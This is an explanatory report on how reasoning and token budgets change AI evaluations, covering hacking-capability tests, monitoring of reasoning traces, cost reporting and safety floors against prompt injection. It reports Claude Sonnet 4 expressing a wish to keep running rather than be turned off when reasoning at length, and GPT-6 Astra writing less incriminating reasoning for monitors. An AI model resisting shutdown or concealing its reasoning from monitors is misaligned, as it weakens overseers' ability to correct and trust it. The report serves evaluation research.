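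The researchers also let the models choose how long to reason, collected five replies to each question, and compared the shorter replies with the longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest replies and 30% of its longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget. Similarly, on logic puzzles, several models did better when asked to reason for longer, but several did worse in their longer replies when they chose the length themselves.

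When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning made them rely less on sensible assumptions and more on misleading clues, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high even with longer reasoning.

Longer reasoning also changed one safety measure, how often Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be turned off. The rate fell from 60% of responses with little reasoning to 47% with more, according to the summary of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The model tended to deny any sense of self-preservation when it didn't reason, but often expressed a wish to continue when it reasoned at length.

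Those are answers to questions about being turned off, not attempts to prevent it, and the shorter answers may only be more rehearsed. The paper describes this pattern as specific to Sonnet 4 and reports that concerning behavior varied between models. If the trend is real, Sonnet 4 would look more willing to be turned off in a test without reasoning than in one with long reasoning. An evaluator comparing it with another model on this measure would need to test both at several reasoning lengths.

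### Reading the trace

Effort also affects how much reasoning there is for a person or a monitoring program to read. Customers can't always check this themselves. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI shows them only summaries and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default. For these models, the companies' own tests are the main source of evidence on this.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehavior than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the traces, some of that drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior. However, Forkast, a news site, reports that monitoring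 based on actions alone worked better for Astra than for Sol.

OpenAI suggests that the risk of undetected misbehavior may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, because a model that has to write out many steps to complete a task leaves more evidence in its trace. If so, operators who rely on traces would have a reason to be careful with low effort settings. However, a model can write a longer trace without revealing more.

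Anthropic's audit measures how often a reasoning trace is hard for a person to follow and how often it contains reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the output. Both problems were slightly more common in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. An operator who wants to replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at high effort would need these measurements for each model at its chosen effort level, along with accuracy and cost.

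## Testing for dangerous capabilities with larger budgets

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network, and the results can affect whether its developer releases it. When the budget for such a test is wrong, it is usually too small, because the evaluator may stop the model at a budget that a determined user would exceed. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. A test with too few tokens elicits less than the model can do, so the model looks less dangerous than it is.

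### Up to 100 million tokens per run

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. It tested them on five benchmarks: command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam).

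The researchers added earlier AISI results on hacking. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

These budgets count every token the model processes, including its input. An agent's software usually sends the history of the task back to the model at each step, so the same text can count many times. The researchers estimate that 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. The totals are therefore not comparable with caps on output alone. In the main experiment, the model could reason for at most 16,000 tokens at each step, so a larger budget allowed more steps and attempts, not one very long reasoning trace.

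In each run, the model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same one. In the main experiment, each model ran ten times on every task. In five of those runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it received only confirmation that the answer was saved. The hacking results came from five runs per task, all with feedback.

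### From single runs to a curve

To draw a success curve, the researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

score(t) = runs with a correct answer within t tokens / all runs.

Suppose a model makes five runs at a task. Three first succeed after 0.4 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and two never succeed. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million, so one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for that test the researchers used each run's best mark and the point at which the model first reached it.

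This kind of curve can't fall, because a correct answer keeps counting even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. It therefore can't show the kind of harm from longer reasoning that Gema and colleagues found. It also overstates how useful runs without feedback would be, since a real user wouldn't know which of several answers to keep. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in those runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

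### What the usual budgets miss

The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the study's limit, averaged over the six models and both kinds of run. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the usual budget. The last column converts each gain to a common scale by dividing it by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
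|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but they seem to describe how much the gain varied between models. If so, some models gained very little on FrontierMath while others gained more than 20 points. The average gain of 11.7 points could also easily shift, because the benchmark had only 12 problems and the gain amounts to about one and a half of them. The problems are public, so the newer models may have trained on some of them.

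TerminalBench's gain looks small because the budget grew by only 37%. At that rate of improvement, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from a budget 625 times as large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Of the published budgets for software tasks, only the largest are big enough for evaluators to capture most of that gain.

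On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the improvement came from retries, which added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 9.3 points without that feedback. Users who ask open questions rarely have correct answers to check against, so the larger figure overstates what most users would get. Feedback is more realistic in programming and hacking, where running the code or testing the attack shows whether it worked.

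McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent program, or scaffold, for their main experiment. They treat their results as a lower bound because a program designed for a particular task might use the same tokens better. The researchers also checked 61 published descriptions of other tests and found that 42 gave no token limit, so readers can't tell how tight those budgets were.

### Which curves were still rising

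If a curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

A curve counted as level if its slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. This threshold is so sensitive that a single late success in 60 FrontierMath runs, which adds 1.7 points, is enough to make a curve count as rising. On the capture-the-flag tasks, with 355 runs per model, two late successes are enough.

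By this rule, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving at 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off well before the limit.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the budget limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving, apparently because it could do no better, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably because it had already completed most of the steps. So if a model's score stops rising as its budget grows, that alone doesn't show that the model is weak or that the test is adequate.

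A curve can also level off because of the test's rules. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of runs ended because the model repeated its answer and 6% because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget would not have changed most of those runs, but a program that pushed the model toward new ideas might have. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens.

### Why newer models gained more

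A newer model could do better by solving harder tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, or using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated all three from the models' release dates. They counted a task as solved if at least two runs succeeded. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks solved, points | Success rate on solved tasks, points | Output tokens per solved task |
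|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

The paper concludes that progress came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably, because token savings were less consistent. This conclusion fairly summarizes the six benchmarks together but understates the token savings in hacking. Even on the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model solved, the newest model used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

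A fixed token budget misses more of what newer models can do when they become able to solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. It would miss less if newer models only learned to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models generally gained more from each increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. This pattern was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks.

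### Widening gaps and changes of order

A model that gains more from a larger budget may only extend a lead it already had. McFadyen and colleagues don't list each model's score at each budget or test for reversals, but a calculation from their rank correlations shows that some pairs of models must have changed places.

The paper uses Kendall's rank correlation, which for final scores is

τ = (pairs in which the newer model leads − pairs in which the older one leads) / all pairs.

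On TerminalBench, the correlation τ between release date and score at the full budget is 0.867, or 13/15. The six models make 15 pairs, so the newer model scored higher in 14 pairs and the older one in one. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.467, or −7/15, between release date and the budget at which a model first scored above 5%. This implies that in four pairs the older model passed 5% at a smaller budget, and so was briefly ahead. It still led at the full budget in at most one of those pairs, so the newer model overtook it in at least three.

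The same calculation gives at least four such pairs on FrontierMath, two on Humanity's Last Exam and about a dozen of the 45 pairs on the capture-the-flag tasks. These reversals are weak because they occur at budgets so small that at least one of the two models had solved almost nothing, and the older model's lead may have been a fraction of a point. The widening gaps matter more to an evaluator, because two models that look about equally capable when tested with a small budget can differ greatly with a large one.

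### Hacking with 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported that the usual limits were too low for hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

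The average attempt under AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each, while an attacker may have only one target. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and 30% of attempts succeed, a success costs about $33.

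Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that, across 289 hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose in proportion to a skilled person's time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

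The token budget affects a model's estimated *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete. AISI's 80% time horizon is the time a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

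Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the collection. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI set the limit at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, knowing that this understates what models can do. It reports that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

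More tokens also can't improve a score that is already perfect. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens. Testing a model like that requires harder tasks as well as a larger budget, and AISI has since built several such tasks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

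### When a release decision depends on the budget

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose its developer adds stronger safeguards before releasing any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time. The same model would fall below that threshold when tested with 2 million tokens but could exceed it with 50 million.

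The budget at which it crosses the threshold depends on the shape of the curve. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points in its hacking tests. There are about 4.6 doublings between 2 million and 50 million tokens, so each would add about 5.4 points in this example. The expected score at 10 million tokens is then

5 + 5.4 × log₂(10 / 2) ≈ 17.5%,

which is still below the threshold. The model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who raised the budget fivefold and stopped there would still reach the wrong decision.

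A single long run can also understate the risk, because an attacker may divide the same budget among several attempts. On all five benchmarks in the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, splitting the full budget into ten separate runs raised the chance that at least one would succeed. The average increase was 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models benefited less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The best way to use a budget therefore differs between models, and a test that allows only one way can put some of them at a disadvantage.

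A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some control over the budget because it can limit how much each customer uses, but it loses that control if it lets people download the model. In July 2026, AISI reported that downloadable models were closer to the leading closed models at hacking than in 2025, when it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because falling prices let more people afford larger budgets.

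### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses this problem but sets no token budget. It covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, and the Commission enforces them from August 2026.

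Companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimize the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. The code lists "adapting test-time compute" among these methods, along with better tools, better prompts and further training. Elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could achieve and how the company expects people to use the model. A company that tests with 2 million tokens when a plausible attacker could afford 50 million would struggle to meet that standard.

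The code also requires "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators must have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. But it doesn't specify how to decide whether a budget is adequate, or require results at more than one budget.

It also doesn't specify how much a misuser can spend. Its separate definition of threats to companies' own security describes attackers with up to €1 million for one operation. At AISI's average cost of $10 per attempt, that would pay for about 100,000 attempts.

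Whether a model qualifies for the code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer models" could depend heavily on the test budget. A company can skip independent external evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on "light-weight benchmarks" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. If the two models tie at a small token budget and the new model scores higher only at 50 million tokens, it could appear to qualify. The code partly guards against this by requiring the company to allow a margin for measurement error and to have no other reasonable grounds to think that the new model is materially riskier. A company that knew its newer models gained more from large budgets would have such grounds.

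Developers were already making some adjustments to budgets by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives two examples from developers' reports: flexible token limits in hacking tests, and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Risk and the attacker's computation

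A budget can also describe how much effort it takes to make a model produce harmful output. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose plotting, for each amount of computation spent on an attack, the share of harmful requests on which it has succeeded. They measure computation in arithmetic operations, so that attacks needing little computation and attacks needing a lot fit on one scale. This attacker's budget is separate from the number of tokens the defending model may use to reason.

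The researchers tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack and up to ten attempts per request. They summarize the results by the average computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. For one kind of attack, the average was 21 trillion operations against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 26 trillion against the final version of Tulu 3 8B. After ten attempts, the same attack had succeeded on 86% of requests against Qwen and 90% against Tulu. Tulu looks safer by the first measure and Qwen by the second, and both differences exceed the paper's margins of error.

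Part of Tulu's apparent advantage may come from its size. The calculation includes the computation needed to run the target model, so a larger model takes more computation to attack even if it is no more resistant. Someone who attacks a model through a commercial service pays the provider's price, which isn't necessarily proportional to the number of operations.

The kind of attack mattered even more. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of another from 36% to 67%. A curve for a single kind of attack can therefore rank the wrong model as safest, however large the budget.

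## Reporting results over a range of budgets and choosing a model from them

The success curves in AISI's hacking tests are *performance profiles*, which give a model's results as a function of the budget instead of as one number. Computer scientists used such profiles in the 1980s to plan how long a program should work on a problem. Their work helps explain what a buyer or an evaluator can learn from a profile, though language models differ from those programs in ways that limit the comparison.

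### Programs that can stop at any time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition blocks part of its view, so it has to classify each object after it appears and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available varies. The robot needs a program that can return an answer whenever time runs out, and a better answer if it has more time. Dean and Boddy named such programs *anytime algorithms*.

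They drew profiles of several shapes. In one, quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly. In another, the program returns nothing useful until it finishes:

quality = 0 before time T, and a fixed value from time T onward.

On any single problem, a reasoning model under a hard cap has a one-step profile: it gives no answer if the cap is below T, the length of its full reply, and its full answer otherwise. Benchmark curves look smooth only because T differs from problem to problem. Dean and Boddy argued that programs with a one-step profile do badly when the available time varies a lot. This is also a reason to force the model to answer at the cap instead of simply cutting it off.

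A forced answer also uses tokens. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), the model can even keep reasoning after the interruption, so a tester should count the tokens it writes afterwards as well as those in the trace.

Even with forced answers, a language model is only partly an anytime algorithm. Dean and Boddy assumed that more time never makes the answer worse, but Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning did make it worse. Developers also usually train for accuracy after complete reasoning, which does little to teach a model to produce a usable answer early. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training with randomly chosen reasoning budgets. The model must summarize an answer at set points in its reasoning and is rewarded when the answer is right. This method outperformed GRPO, a common training method,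 both at the early stopping points and after full reasoning. A model's score at a small budget therefore depends partly on whether its developer trained it to answer when interrupted.

Some programs must be given their time limit before they start. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) calls these *contract algorithms* and warns that they may return a meaningless result if interrupted early. A model that plans around an announced limit is similar. If it is told it has 16,000 tokens, it may spend the first 8,000 exploring, and its answer at that point could be worse than if it had been told 8,000 from the start.

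Rerunning a contract algorithm with double the limit each time makes it interruptible but uses more tokens. With limits of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the four runs use 15,000 tokens in total. If the last run is interrupted just before it finishes, the user has only the answer from the 4,000-token run, after using almost four times as many tokens as that answer needed. With more doublings, this worst-case ratio approaches four.

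Dean and Boddy used profiles to divide time rather than to rank programs. If several objects are waiting, the robot should give the next slice of time to the one whose curve is rising fastest. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveyed the harder problem of managing a system built from several anytime algorithms. An agent faces much the same problem when its planning, searching and checking share one token budget.

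### What evaluators now propose

Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude from their four-model experiment that a benchmark ranks models differently at each budget, and they ask testers to report accuracy at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar recommendation for tests of advanced models. They add that evaluators should describe the whole protocol, including how often a model may submit an answer, and should compare generations of models under the same protocol and range of budgets. They consider both ends of the range important for safety, because tests at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve and tests at low budgets show what someone with little money could.

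Deciding how far the range should extend is harder. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets, though it lists whether this is feasible as an open question. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed plotting performance against computation for the same reason. He also wants preparedness frameworks, the policies developers use to manage dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use of large amounts of computation.

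ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, began requiring cost figures after OpenAI's o3 produced two results at different computing budgets. The model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with much more computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task and joins each model's results at different reasoning levels with a line.

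The cost on that plot is a model's average spending, not a limit. A model that averages $1 per task may spend 20 cents on most tasks and $5 on a few, and a $1 cap would cut off the expensive ones. A buyer can use the plot to estimate a monthly bill, but not to predict the score under a cap. The leaderboard also omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, so it can't show where an expensive model's score levels off as spending rises. It marks tasks as incorrect if a model did not produce full test outputs.

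After plotting a curve, evaluators still have to decide which number, if any, should summarize it. A July 2026 note by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, describes the options without recommending one. The choice can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A scores 40, 75 and 90 with 500, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, while model B scores 65, 72 and 74.

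- *Score at a fixed budget* favors B at 500 tokens and A at the other two.
- *Score at the plateau*, where more spending adds little, is about 74 for B. A has no plateau in this range, so its 90 is only a lower bound.
- *Spending needed for a fixed score* favors B if the target is 65, which B reaches with 500 tokens and A does not. If the target is 80, only A reaches it.

METR also describes an *expenditure-adjusted score*, which subtracts the cost of the tokens from the value of the result. Suppose that 1,000 tokens cost one cent and that each run uses its full budget. Moving from B at 4,000 tokens to A at 16,000 costs 12 cents more per task and adds 18 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 12 / 0.18, or about 67 cents. The adjusted score is the most useful summary for a buyer who knows what an answer is worth, but a publisher can't calculate it for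 everyone. METR notes that a raw score is good enough if it hardly changes with spending.

### Tokens, money or time

The horizontal axis can show tokens, money or time, and each leaves something out. Token counts are the easiest to reproduce because they don't depend on prices or server load. But a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one look equally costly when they use the same number of tokens. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and an agent may process far more input tokens than it generates.

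Money puts all this on one scale, but only with some assumptions. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, gives each model a budget of between $1 and $50 per task. It converts the dollars to tokens by assuming that 90% of them will be input. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 and $40 per million, such a mix costs

0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $11.20 per million tokens,

so $1 buys about 89,000 tokens. If half of the tokens turned out to be output, the same 89,000 would cost $2.14. The conversion therefore favors models that write a lot relative to what they read.

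List prices are a poor substitute for measured cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks and compared the cost of each pair. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

The cost of a request is

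input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens,

so a model with a lower price still costs more if it uses enough extra tokens. In the first version of the study, which covered nine tasks, Chen and colleagues give the example of a lottery problem that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which comes to 1.4 cents. Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, which comes to 3.7 cents. The visible solutions were about equally long, and nearly all of the difference was in the reasoning traces (461 tokens against 11,749).

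Ignoring the cost of reasoning tokens removed 70% of the reversals across that version's tasks. The later version, which includes agents, also attributes some of the cost differences to the number of turns, since one model may take ten times as many turns as another to do the same task.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $9.45 on the AIME problems and GPT-5.2 cost $6.19, but on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude cost $41.20 and GPT-5.2 cost $68.70. Cost also varies when the same model answers the same question repeatedly. Reasoning tokens differed between runs by a factor of up to 9.7, so estimating cost requires many requests.

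The largest reversal in the study is a factor of 28, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. The study's first version implies that Haiku was not using extended reasoning, so the figure reflects different settings as well as different models. The factor on the same benchmark was 6.2 between Gemini and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned at length.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting and analyzed cost separately from quality. The model with the lower list price may also have given better answers, so the 32% doesn't measure how often a buyer would regret choosing it. *The Price of Thinking* treats a model and its reasoning setting together as the product a customer chooses, which makes sense if changing the setting can affect the bill as much as changing the model.

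Time matters most to a user who is waiting or a robot that has to act, but results measured against time are the hardest to transfer to other setups. The tests with running clocks showed that a faster server can improve a model's score without any change to the model. Customers can sometimes buy more speed, as with Anthropic's fast mode, so the same model can have several curves when results are plotted against time.

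A publisher can let readers choose for themselves by reporting input, reasoning and answer tokens separately for every run, along with the prices on the test date, the measured latency and the hardware, if known. Readers can then recalculate the cost when prices change, which they couldn't do from a chart that shows only dollars because they can't recover the token counts from it.

The vertical axis can mislead too, particularly for safety. Models that resist 99% and 99.9% of attacks look tied on a scale from 0 to 100, although the first fails ten times as often. METR suggests a scale for such cases:

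−log₁₀(1 − success rate).

This gives 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each tenfold reduction in failures takes up the same space on the chart.

### When one long run is enough

If models aren't told about a hard cap, evaluators can get results for the whole range of budgets from one set of long runs by cutting the runs off at each budget, as in the test of six newer models on competition mathematics.

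Forced answers take a little more work. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts each trace at a series of checkpoints, such as every 100 tokens from 200 to 1,600, and asks the model for an answer from each fragment. *LLM Complexity* (2026) does the same with budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Since every point comes from the same trace, differences between budgets reflect the additional reasoning rather than the luck of a new attempt. However, *LLM Complexity* uses extra prompts to continue a trace when necessary. If a model would have stopped at 5,000 tokens, the rest of its curve shows how it performs when pushed to continue, which a deployer who only sets a maximum would never encounter.

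A tester needs separate runs at each limit whenever the limit can change how the model reasons, as announced limits and effort settings can. METR warns that results from one long run and from separate runs are comparable only if the agent's behavior at each point depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects later. It says agents should ideally know their budget and how their work will be scored, but that it is unclear how much difference this makes. The evidence is mixed. Carlon and colleagues found that changing the stated limit hardly affected the length of Qwen3-14B's traces, while Anthropic warns that its models may cut back a task or decline it if the announced budget is too small. A tester could run a small sample both ways and do the full set of separate runs only if the results differ.

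Comparing the long and short replies within a single run can't replace testing several budgets. In *APEX-Accounting*, where the model is told its budget, higher budgets raised scores. But within any one budget, every statistically significant link between tokens and score was negative, because models used more tokens on harder tasks and still did worse on them. A buyer who saw only one budget could wrongly conclude that using fewer tokens would improve the results.

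Readers of a safety curve need to know which kind of limit produced it, because the same model can produce a falling curve under one kind and a rising curve under another. If an agent can act while it reasons, an unannounced cap can only stop it sooner. An agent that obeys a planted instruction after 3,000 tokens has also obeyed it under every larger cap, so in a curve from one set of runs, resistance can only stay level or fall as the cap rises. If the model is instead forced to answer at each checkpoint and has taken no earlier actions, it makes a new decision each time, so it may obey the instruction after 500 tokens and resist it after 4,000.

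### What a usable report contains

The table sets out what readers need in order to compare models A and B. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | A and B, with version numbers, both at high effort |
| Budgets | 500, 4,000 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, chosen before testing |
| Kind of limit | Forced answer of up to 200 additional tokens |
| Did the prompt state the limit? | No |
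| Truncation rate for A | 94%, 48% and 3% |
| Truncation rate for B | 35%, 4% and 0% |
| Tasks | 500, the same for both models, each with a planted instruction |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for A's score minus B's at each budget |
| Safety and capability | Both scored on every run |
| Cost and time | Input and output tokens, price on the test date, latency |

The truncation rates show that A's scores at 500 tokens come almost entirely from interrupted reasoning. The report should also state how the tester scored any unfinished answers.

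The uncertainty should be for the difference between the models on the same tasks. If A alone solves *b* of *n* tasks and B alone solves *c*, A's lead is (b − c) / n and its standard error is about

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

At 4,000 tokens, A solves 75% of the 500 tasks and B solves 72%. If A solves 60 tasks that B fails and B solves 45 that A fails, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the models could be equally good. If those counts are 20 and 5, the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, and the lead is probably real. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the paired results to tell which case they are looking at.

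Scoring safety and capability on the same runs lets a tester count how often a model both completes its task and resists the planted instructions. Separate scores give only a range for this figure. Suppose A completes 75% of its tasks at 4,000 tokens and resists 60% of the planted instructions. It could do both in anywhere from 35% to 60% of runs, depending on how much the failures overlap. For B, with 72% on both measures, the range is 44% to 72%. Scoring both on each run also identifies models that count as resisting only because they fail to do anything.

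### Choosing a model with a safety floor

A deployer can set a *safety floor*, the lowest safety score it will accept, and then choose the most capable model that meets the floor at its planned budget. The next table shows the capability scores of A and B alongside invented scores for resistance to prompt injection. The floor is 65.

| Budget in tokens | A's capability | A's resistance | B's capability | B's resistance | Choice |
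|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 35 | 65 | 70 | B |
| 4,000 | 75 | 60 | 72 | 72 | B |
| 16,000 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 72 | A |

At 500 tokens, B is better on both measures. At 4,000 tokens, A is more capable but misses the floor by five points, so the deployer chooses B. At 16,000 tokens, both models meet the floor, so the deployer chooses A because it is more capable.

Testing at three budgets shows only roughly where the choice changes. If each score changes linearly with the logarithm of the budget, A becomes more capable than B at about 3,200 tokens and reaches the floor at about 5,700. Between those budgets, ranking by capability alone would put A ahead of B, even though the deployer has ruled A out for falling below the floor. The actual scores may not follow this pattern, so a deployer with a budget of 6,000 tokens should test at 6,000 instead of relying on the estimate.

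The choice of model depends on the safety floor. With a floor of 60, the deployer would choose A at 4,000 tokens. With a floor of 75, neither model would be acceptable at the two smaller budgets, and the deployer would have to pay for more tokens, add other protection or not deploy. A weighted average of safety and capability avoids such sharp changes but lets capability make up for poor safety. At 4,000 tokens, A and B tie if capability counts for 80% of the total, and A scores higher if it counts for more.

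Comparing a score with the floor should also allow for sampling error. B resists 70% of attacks at 500 tokens. If that figure comes from 500 independent attacks, the 95% interval is about 66% to 74%, which is above the floor. With 100 attacks, the interval is about 61% to 79%, so B's true rate may be below the floor. A cautious deployer would require the lower end of the interval to be above the floor, though even then the score covers only the attacks in the test.

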